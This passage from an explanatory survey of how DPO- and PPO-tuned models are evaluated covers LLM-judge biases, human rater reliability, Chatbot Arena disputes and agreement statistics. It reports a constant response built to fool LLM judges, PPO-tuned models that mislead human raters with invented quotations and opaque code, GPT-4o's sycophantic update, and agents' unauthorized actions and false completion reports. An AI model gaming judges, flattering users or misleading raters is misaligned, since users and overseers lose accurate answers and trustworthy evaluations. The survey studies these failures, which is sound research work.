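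Instructions to be fair do not appear to fix GPT-4's bias toward models trained on GPT output. On pairs with human labels, the researchers measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favored such a model than it wrongly favored the other model. The difference was 17.8 points with the original prompt, 18.3 with a prompt designed to reduce the bias, and 15.6 when GPT-4 reasoned step by step. Adjusting its scores with a separate calibration set reduced the difference to 7.3. The safest choice is a judge from a model family that had no part in creating the training data, but this is hard to arrange because developers often don't disclose the source of their data.

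### A constant answer that wins benchmarks

Some text can completely fool a judge. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant response to every instruction. They designed the response without seeing the benchmarks' questions and tested it on three popular benchmarks, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Benchmark | Constant response | Best verified model in late 2024 |
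|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

A person would never prefer the constant response to a real answer. Its win rate on AlpacaEval was 76.9% before length control, which raised the rate further by giving the response extra credit for being short. Responses that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons, so exploiting the judge took deliberate work.

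Researchers who compare their own DPO and PPO models have no reason to submit such text, but the result shows that a model can achieve a high win rate without answering the questions. It also shows that win rates that correlate strongly with human votes across ordinary models can still be misleading for an unusual one. Reading a few answers would expose the null model immediately.

### Panels of judges

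As with reward models, combining several judges can cancel some of their separate errors. In *UDA*, Zhang and colleagues had ten models judge one another's answers to the Arena-Hard questions. GPT-4o rated its own answers 38% lower than the other judges did on average, while GLM-4-Flash rated its own 90% higher. The researchers then trained a small network, without human labels, to adjust each judge's ratings toward the consensus. On 100 new prompts, the average correlation between the judges' ratings and human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

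The method pulls unusual judges toward the group, which helps the worst judges most but can make an especially good one slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues warn that it can also reinforce a bias most judges share, such as a preference for wordy answers.

The advertising study by Ai and colleagues shows that a panel of judges can add little when its members make similar mistakes. People compared versions of 258 chatbot answers, each version with an advertisement in one of four places. They answered six questions about each pair, such as which version read more naturally and which they preferred overall, and could choose a tie. The researchers then tested how often judges predicted the human choices on conversations held back from training.

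| Judge | Advertisement labeled as sponsored | Advertisement not labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Best single leading model | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Majority vote of eight leading models | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B before training on human choices | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after training on human choices | 50.5% | 55.8% |

The vote was no better than the best single model, partly because the judges shared a strong preference for advertisements at the end of the answer. On overall preference, seven of the eight ranked that position first whether or not the advertisement was labeled. People ranked it first only for labeled advertisements, and preferred unlabeled ones late in the answer but not at the end.

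### Judges that reason before answering

Step-by-step reasoning helps most when a judge can check an answer by working out the solution. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge two answers to a problem in which a customer buys books for a total of $280. One answer gave $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 calculated the three subtotals correctly, but added them up to $295 and judged that answer correct. When it solved the problem without seeing the answers, it got $280.

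GPT-4 judged answers to ten mathematics questions, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. The number fell to 6 when the prompt told GPT-4 to solve the problem before judging, and to 3 when GPT-4 first solved the problem in a separate call and then received its own solution as a reference. The separate call helped because it prevented the answers under evaluation from influencing the solution.

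Training a model to reason at length does not necessarily remove its biases. Chen and colleagues compared three models built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base. The ordinary instruction-tuned model overrated its own answers by 2.6 percentage points relative to the gold judgment. A reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output overrated its own by 4.8 points, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B did so by 0.6. QwQ's figure is low partly because the gold judgment already gave its answers a win rate of 92.4%, which left little room to overrate them. Three models are too few to show whether reasoning increases or reduces self-preference.

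### Judges trained on human labels

The small Qwen judge in the advertising study, trained on people's choices with DPO, was more accurate on average than all eight leading models, but its advantage depended on the question. On overall preference, it was right 59% of the time for unlabeled advertisements, compared with 55% for the best of the eight. For labeled advertisements, GPT-5.4 was slightly more accurate, at 55% compared with 54% for the Qwen judge.

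Much of the improvement came from learning when people see no difference. With unlabeled advertisements, the trained judge identified 53% of the comparisons that people judged to be ties, while GPT-5.4 identified 3%. Ai and colleagues trained and tested the judge on the same narrow task, so the result supports collecting human labels for the task at hand, but it does not support replacing leading models with small judges in general.

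Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, found a similar advantage with a lighter form of training. Their judges scored customer-service replies from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. The researchers used 9,615 human-rated replies to train only 32 vectors placed before the judge's prompt, leaving the model itself unchanged. On all three qualities, the adapted Qwen 3.5 9B's ratings were closer to human ratings than those of GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra.

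The comparison somewhat favored the trained judges. For each quality, the researchers reported whichever of two training variants had the better test results, and they gave the GPT models only a short description of the scale. Better instructions can make a large difference without any training. When Qwen 3.5 9B received the full guidelines that the human raters had used, its agreement with the raters on toxicity rose from −0.40 to 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

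## How human ratings are collected and how reliable they are

Two research teams can report different win rates for the same DPO and PPO model answers if they hire different people to rate them, give the raters different instructions or count ties differently. Each of these choices affects what the ratings measure.

### Choices that shape a rating

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and screened them, partly by how well their choices matched the researchers' own. Bai and colleagues did not filter the HH-RLHF crowdworkers by agreement. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, recruited native English speakers with perfect approval records on Prolific, a site for paid online studies. As an attention check, they sometimes showed raters an answer to a different prompt, and the raters scored it below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time.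 Checks like this catch careless raters, but screening by agreement also excludes careful people whose tastes differ from the researchers', so it can raise agreement while making the ratings less representative.

The instructions given to raters affect what their scores measure. Hosking and colleagues asked one group to score answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group checked each answer for listed errors, such as repetition and false statements, before giving an overall score. The second group's scores correlated more closely with almost every type of error. InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same person could prefer different answers at the two stages.

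Researchers usually hide which model wrote each answer, since a rater who knows may favor the newer or more famous one. Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, discards votes in which an answer gives away the model's identity. Researchers also vary the order of the answers, because people have position biases too. Arena found that voters favored the answer on the left in comparisons it had inserted into ordinary chats. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company has corrected for this bias since May 2026.

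Letting raters declare a tie matters a great deal when answers are similar. The HH-RLHF data record no ties. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 trained raters rejudge 1,400 conversations from that dataset with a neutral option. The raters chose it in 43.9% of harmlessness judgments and 31.1% of helpfulness judgments. Without that option, many of them would have been close to guessing. If two raters agreed on the 60% of pairs that were clear and guessed on the rest, they would agree only 80% of the time.

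The share of ties also depends on who is rating. Ten people worked on both tasks, and those who often chose "neutral" on one tended to do so on the other, with a correlation of 0.73. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that tie rates from studies with different raters may not be comparable.

Finally, researchers have to combine the votes into one label. If each of five raters independently picks the correct answer 70% of the time, a majority vote is correct 84% of the time. A majority vote works less well when there is no correct answer. If 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, a majority of five randomly chosen users will pick A 68% of the time, and the label will not show that users were split.

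### Crowdworkers, experts and open voting

Paid crowdworkers can supply thousands of ratings under the same instructions. Hosking and colleagues collected 4,440 in their first experiment, paying £0.30 for scoring a pair of answers and £0.60 for checking a pair for errors. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, but paying per task still rewards speed. Crowdworkers also seldom have specialist knowledge.

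Experts can catch errors that crowdworkers miss, but experts are scarce. Gou and Nguyen's three experts rated answers to 100 prompts, which gives a 60% win rate a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Sometimes the experts are the researchers themselves, who know what result they expect. Hosking and colleagues used their own labels as the expert standard for 300 answers and acknowledged that the labels were not strictly unbiased.

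On Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a prompt, read two anonymous answers and vote for one or declare a tie. The voters know what they wanted, unlike labelers who judge answers to other people's prompts. They also come from many places. Frick and colleagues tested reward models on a sample of 16,038 votes from 6,120 people writing in more than 100 languages. English accounted for 55% of the votes. But voters receive no training, nobody checks whether they verified an answer, and they are not a random sample of the people who use language models.

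### How often raters agree

Early work on preference tuning reported agreement as the share of comparisons in which two people chose the same answer. Random guessing would give about 50% agreement.

| Study | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Labelers and researchers | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Researchers with one another | 73% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Labelers who produced the training data | 73% |
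| InstructGPT, 2022 | New labelers, hired without the screening test | 77% |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Crowdworkers and researchers | 63% |

Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Bai and colleagues mostly let their crowdworkers choose the criteria, and had them judge open conversations instead of summaries. Either the looser guidance or the different task could explain the lower figure.

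If every pair had a correct answer and raters made independent mistakes, 73% agreement would mean that each rater chose correctly about 84% of the time, and 63% agreement would mean about 75%. Neither assumption holds in practice, so these figures are useful only as reference points.

Recent datasets show similar levels of disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual ratings in two of them, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which mostly use requests from real users. In MultiPref, four people compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between two answers' scores as a preference. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one rater had a strong preference. In MultiPref, 39% of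 pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and here gives more weight to large disagreements, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, where 1 is perfect agreement.

In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one rater strongly preferred the first answer and at least one other strongly preferred the second. Hesitation between two nearly equal answers does not easily explain such strong disagreement.

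### Error, unclear prompts and taste

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded why raters might have disagreed. One pair could have several causes.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
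| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other 53, and either could suit a particular reader. Another prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One model described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed the command line that a real server would show, so the raters had to guess which response the user wanted.

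More than three quarters of the disagreements involved causes such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt, and far fewer involved errors. The researchers inferred these causes from the answers, in samples of at most a few hundred pairs, and did not ask the raters for their reasons. When three of the researchers independently labeled the same pairs, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but there is good evidence that much disagreement comes from differences in what people want.

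Adding raters reduces the effect of careless mistakes, but it does not remove differences in taste. If a DPO model's answers differ from a PPO model's mainly in length, the human win rate measures how many raters prefer longer answers, so a different group of equally careful raters could reverse the result.

Ordinary reward models do not capture this disagreement well. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, one of the models Zhang and colleagues tested, gave the answer it scored higher an average 84% chance of winning on pairs where raters agreed. On pairs that most raters had called a tie, the average was still 76%. When the researchers trained their own reward models, using every rater's label instead of the majority's did not solve the problem, but a model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer was better at identifying pairs on which people would disagree.

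Low agreement is at least visible in the data. An error that every rater misses causes no disagreement at all.

### Confident answers hide factual errors

Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone makes errors harder to notice. They took requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added hidden instructions telling the models to sound either authoritative or cautious and unsure. Crowdworkers, who were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, then marked factual errors. The researchers carefully checked about 60 of the answers in each style themselves. Both sets of figures exclude refusals.

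| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the styles in the reverse order of the researchers, finding the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. With 60 answers per style, the gap between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers, so the study is weak evidence that confident answers contain more errors. It is much stronger evidence that crowdworkers overlook errors in confident answers, because they reported errors at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate.

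Ratings of assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of quality, although this doesn't show which influenced the other. In the first experiment, refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's overall score far more than a factual error did. Raters also preferred longer answers, until they became repetitive.

Raters' preferences affect preference tuning because reward models learn from them. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had tuned with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that such tuning makes models more assertive, since the models also differed in size and training data.

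### Preference tuning can make wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could spot a model's wrong answers before and after preference tuning. The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

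The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for each task, then trained it further with PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they based the reward on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

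The raters were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew the programming language Python. They had three minutes for a question or ten for a program, did not know whether the output came from the model before or after PPO, and earned more for correct verdicts. This table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs, counting only questions that both models got wrong:

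| Task and reward | Before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

PPO raised overall approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. Researchers who relied only on these human ratings would have reported clear progress.

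Raters worked at least as hard after PPO as before. They used the full three minutes on both versions of the reading task and spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs. The outputs, however, had changed. Before PPO, a model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After PPO, its arguments were consistent and contained invented quotations or statistics that raters found authoritative. The tuned model's programs were harder to read, so raters relied on a few tests of their own, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

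The programming raters' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but only at 0.49 with whether the program was correct. Raters can therefore agree because they check programs in the same way and miss the same errors.

The time limits account for part of the result. Reading 5,000 tokens in three minutes means reading well over 1,000 words a minute, so raters could only skim the passage. With an afternoon, they would probably have caught more errors, but Chatbot Arena voters and many paid raters also work quickly. The reward also mattered. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. They did not test DPO, which trains models on the same kinds of human choices and could in principle produce the same behavior.

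### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI explained the decision that May in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*. The update had been trained with a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, results on the standard offline tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update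 because of the user ratings, and later called this the wrong decision.

The users in the trial may have reported their preferences accurately. A person can sincerely enjoy hearing that a rash plan is brilliant, even though the damage comes later or falls on someone else. More ratings of the same kind would have made OpenAI more confident in the same mistake. Because the update combined several changes, we cannot tell from this case how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give testers' impressions more weight and treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release.

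### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena fits the Bradley-Terry formula to all the votes at once, estimating one strength for each model rather than one reward for each answer. A plain average of wins would favor models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena then rescales the strengths so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% against C. Each gap is about 70.4 points, so A leads C by about 141 points and should win about 69% of votes against it, even if the two never meet.

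The same regression can separate some effects of style from the rest of a score. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for length, headings, bold text and lists. The length term is

$$\gamma\,\frac{\ell_{\text{left}} - \ell_{\text{right}}}{\ell_{\text{left}} + \ell_{\text{right}}}$$

where $\ell$ is an answer's length in tokens and $\gamma$ measures how strongly length affects votes. Dividing by the total means that 20 extra tokens count for much more in a short answer than in a long one. Length turned out to have the largest effect of the four. With the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. As with length-controlled AlpacaEval, the correction can also penalize an answer that is longer because it is more thorough.

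Small differences in Arena score often do not show which model people prefer. Since November 2025, Arena has shown a range of possible ranks next to each model's position. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank also counts every model whose interval overlaps with its own, since any of those models could be ahead. Under this rule, the highest-scoring of the nine DPO-tuned models of Frick and colleagues has a range of 1 to 4, and the lowest-scoring has a range of 6 to 9. About 2,000 votes per model were enough to separate the top group from the bottom group, but not to determine the order within each group.

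### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entry on Chatbot Arena turned out to be a version customized to appeal to human voters. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the site's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer. They also added the publicly released version to the site.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticized the leaderboard more broadly, using data on two million votes and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The study found that some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

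Choosing the best of several versions' noisy scores makes the published score too high, even if the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues demonstrated the noise by entering two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied, correctly, that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals and differed only by chance. With intervals of about 21 points either way, the scores of two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But a company that publishes only its best result exploits these chance differences, so the reply does not answer the criticism.

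The two sides disagreed more sharply about the size of the effect. The original paper gives inconsistent figures for its simulation, reporting a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena objected that these gains depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive. That is plausible if only luck is involved, because with a standard error of 5 points, the highest-scoring of 50 identical versions would score about 11 points too high on average.

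Larger gains require real differences in how much voters like the versions. Arena regards finding the best version as a legitimate use of the site. Singh and colleagues worry that companies are tuning models to Arena's voters instead of improving the models generally. In one of their experiments, raising the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language-model judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain in human votes.

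The dispute was partly about what counts as an open model. Arena objected to its critics' estimate that open-source models received under 9% of the data, and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The critics' estimate covers only fully open-source models. If models that publish only their weights are included, the critics' total is 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. The critics' complaint about unequal exposure remains, since the most frequently shown Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34% of a day's votes, ten times the maximum for the startup Reka. Arena said it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users.

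Arena, formerly LMArena, has since changed some of its rules. An earlier version of its *Leaderboard Policy* marked a score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than 10 models at once before release. Since September 2025, any model tested anonymously before release carries a "preliminary" label until enough new votes arrive. In the same month, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

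The April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* allow every developer to test several private versions and commit Arena to publishing a list of retired models. Developers can still withdraw a private version without publishing its score, which Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to forbid. The new votes largely correct for luck, but they do not stop developers from tuning models to Arena's voters.

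If a team uses human ratings to choose the best of ten DPO checkpoints and then reports those same ratings, the result will be too high, and a PPO model with only one checkpoint will look worse by comparison. Collecting new ratings of the chosen checkpoint would avoid this.

### Where people are the right reference

An evaluation of which answer people prefer is trying to measure human choices, which a reward model or a GPT judge can only predict. Developers train most reward models on human choices and test judges against them, so errors in the human data can spread to both. A separate check against people can reveal errors that the reward model or judge has added.

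This argument is strongest when the raters resemble the intended users and can judge the answer by reading it, as with tone, clarity or whether a summary covers a short post. It is weaker when the right choice depends on facts that raters have no time to check. For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues took their correct answers from groups of three to five people who had worked without a time limit. For programs, they used an average of 34 tests per problem. Both methods still rely on human judgment, but it is slower and more careful than a quick vote.

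Ratings of single answers are also unreliable for judging effects that appear later, as with GPT-4o's flattery, or performance on long tasks whose intermediate steps users do not see. Arena no longer relies on votes alone for such tasks. Its leaderboard for AI agents, opened in June 2026, uses measures such as how often users express disapproval or have to retry. In October, the company added an index of failures such as unauthorized actions and false reports of finished work.

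## How agreement between evaluators is calculated

Researchers can measure agreement between two evaluators, such as a GPT judge and a person, at two levels. Per-item agreement is how often the two choose the same answer in individual comparisons. Method-level agreement is how closely their rankings of whole models or training methods match. Whether PPO beats DPO is a method-level question, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that researchers often justify a judge by its high per-item agreement with people.

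### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement, the share of matching choices, can be high because one model nearly always wins. Two raters who each choose that model 85% of the time agree on $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 74.5\%$ of items even if their choices are unrelated. Some real comparisons are more lopsided. In one test of the emotional-support system by Han and colleagues, GPT-4o mini chose the system's replies over a rival's 97.8% of the time, and another judge, GLM-4.5-Air, did so 90.6% of the time. At those rates, the two judges would agree on 89% of items even if their choices were unrelated.

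Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two raters for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater picks each model. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two raters each pick model A over model B 85% of the time and agree on 80% of items, kappa is $(0.80-0.745)/(1-0.745) = 0.22$. If each picked the two models equally often, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60.

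Kappa also depends on how one-sided the comparison is. Two raters who each identify the better answer 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, agree on 82% of items. Their kappa is 0.64 if each model is better on half the prompts, but 0.48 if one model is better on 85% of them. The raters are equally accurate in both cases, so kappas are hard to compare when win rates are very different.

Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula for larger groups. Every item must have the same number of ratings, but these can come from different people. Each item's score is the share of rater pairs that agree. Five raters who split four to one form ten pairs, six of which agree, so that item scores 0.6. A three-to-two split scores 0.4. The average score across items is $p_o$, and $p_e$ is calculated from how often the whole group chose each option.

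Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. Alpha allows for missing ratings and can give large disagreements more weight. If researchers measure disagreement on a five-point scale by the squared difference, a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 1 against a 2.

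### Correlations between scores and between rankings

Agreement between numerical scores is usually measured with the Pearson correlation, which shows how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Constant errors don't affect it, so a judge that scored every answer 23 points above the human rating would still correlate perfectly with the human ratings. Tiwari therefore also reported the average error and the average overrating.

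At the method level, researchers compare rankings with Spearman's $\rho$ or Kendall's $\tau$. With $m$ methods and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{C - D}{m(m-1)/2}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks, $C$ is the number of pairs of methods that both evaluators put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Both measures run from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

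Rank correlations can be high even when the judge gets the comparison of interest wrong. If people rank four methods in the order hybrid, PPO, DPO, SFT and a judge ranks them hybrid, DPO, PPO, SFT, Spearman's $\rho$ is 0.8 and Kendall's $\tau$ is 0.67, even though the judge has reversed DPO and PPO. With only four methods, a random order would reach a $\rho$ of 0.8 or more one time in six.

### Random error shrinks a lead

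If a judge agrees with people more than half the time, and its mistakes don't depend on which model wrote the answer, those mistakes shrink a model's lead but don't reverse it. The reward model in an earlier example, which agreed with people 57% of the time, had this effect. If people prefer a DPO model's answer to the SFT model's on 58% of prompts, and a judge picks the answer they prefer 65% of the time, the DPO model's measured win rate is $0.58 \times 0.65 + 0.42 \times 0.35 = 52.4\%$.

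In general, if $\theta$ is the true win rate, $q$ is the probability that the judge is right and $p$ is the win rate it reports, then

$$p = \theta q + (1-\theta)(1-q), \qquad \theta = \frac{p + q - 1}{2q - 1}$$

The first formula is equivalent to $p - \tfrac12 = (2q-1)(\theta - \tfrac12)$. Random error therefore multiplies every lead over 50% by $2q-1$, which is 0.3 here, so an 8-point lead becomes 2.4 points. At $q = 0.5$ the judge's verdicts contain no information, and the second formula divides by zero.

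### Biased error can create a lead

A judge that favors one method can create a lead where none exists, as well as reverse a real one. In this invented case, methods A and B both play the same opponent and are equally good:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| True win rate | 55% | 55% |
| Judge picks the method's answer when it is better | 80% | 90% |
| Judge picks the method's answer when it is worse | 20% | 40% |
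| Win rate according to the judge | 53% | 67.5% |
| Items the judge gets right | 80% | 76.5% |
| Kappa between the judge and the truth | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The judge is right on more than three quarters of the items for both methods, but its mistakes account for B's entire apparent lead of 14.5 points. It wrongly credits A on 9% of all items and wrongly denies A credit on 11%, so those mistakes nearly cancel. For B, the figures are 18% and 5.5%. Raw agreement and kappa both count these mistakes without recording which method they helped, so neither is enough to establish a ranking.

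Dorner and colleagues calculated that a judge that agrees with people on a share $a$ of items can misstate a win rate by up to $1-a$ in either direction. Agreement alone therefore guarantees that the judge ranks two methods correctly only if their true win rates differ by more than $2(1-a)$, which is 40 percentage points at 80% agreement. For methods a point or two apart, agreement would have to be above 99% for each method separately. This is a worst case, and a real judge's errors often partly cancel, but the agreement figure doesn't show whether they do.

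Scoring models against a judge's answers can completely reverse their ranking. Suppose several models answer two-choice questions, and each is right on every question the judge gets right, plus some others. Those extra correct answers differ from the judge's and count as mistakes, so the best model comes last. In a more realistic test, Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers to grade the ten leading models of July 2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama was right 79% of the time, but the resulting ranking differed greatly from the true one.

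### How many comparisons a ranking needs

With $n$ independent comparisons, the standard error of a win rate $p$ is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 500 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 points. A 5-point margin takes only about 385 comparisons, but that is too few to distinguish 55% from 50% reliably. A method with a true win rate of 55% would reach statistical significance only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about 780 comparisons. With the judge that is right 65% of the time, the 5-point lead shrinks to 1.5 points, and the number of comparisons needed rises to about 8,700.

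These figures apply to a direct comparison between two methods. If DPO and PPO are instead each compared with the SFT model, both win rates have sampling error, and detecting a difference between true win rates of 50% and 55% takes about 1,560 prompts per method. Using the same prompts for both usually reduces this number, because both methods are more likely to win on prompts that the SFT model answers badly.

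Repeated ratings of one prompt are not independent. If a DPO model happens to give an excellent answer to one question, most raters will prefer it, and their votes largely repeat the same information. With $k$ ratings per prompt, $n$ ratings in total and a correlation $c$ between ratings of the same prompt, the standard error becomes

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big(1+(k-1)c\big)}$$

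Suppose five people rate the answers to each of 100 prompts and $c = 0.4$. The 500 ratings give the same precision as 192 independent ones, so the standard error is 3.6 points rather than the 2.2 expected if all 500 were independent. With unlimited raters on those 100 prompts, the precision would still not exceed that of 250 independent ratings. Running a highly repeatable judge five times on the same prompt adds almost no precision over running it once.

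Researchers can use a bootstrap to estimate how much a win rate varies. They draw prompts at random with replacement, keep all the ratings of each prompt together, recalculate the win rate, and repeat this many times. To compare two models, Fiedler (2026) recommends in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that researchers also keep both models' results on each prompt together.

### Correcting a judge by its measured error rates

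A larger sample cannot remove bias, but a set of comparisons that people have also labeled can reveal it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + \hat q_0 - 1}{\hat q_1 + \hat q_0 - 1}$$

The hats mark estimates. $q_1$ is how often the judge picks the method's answer when people prefer it, and $q_0$ is how often the judge picks the opponent's answer when people prefer that one. For method A, the formula gives $(0.53+0.8-1)/(0.8+0.8-1) = 55\%$. For method B, it gives $(0.675+0.6-1)/(0.9+0.6-1) = 55\%$, which removes B's false lead over A.

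The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one. With $m_1$ human-labeled items that the method won and $m_0$ that it lost, the variance is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

More judge verdicts shrink only the first term of the numerator, and the other two terms shrink only with more human labels. For method A with 200 human labels, the margin of error is about 9 points even with unlimited judge verdicts. Calculating the win rate from those human labels alone gives a margin of about 7 points.

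Lee and colleagues calculated that a judge must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to beat human labels alone, if the judge is equally accurate on wins and losses and the true win rate is near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough. When the researchers corrected GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts using 10% of the Arena votes, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to settle most comparisons of DPO and PPO.

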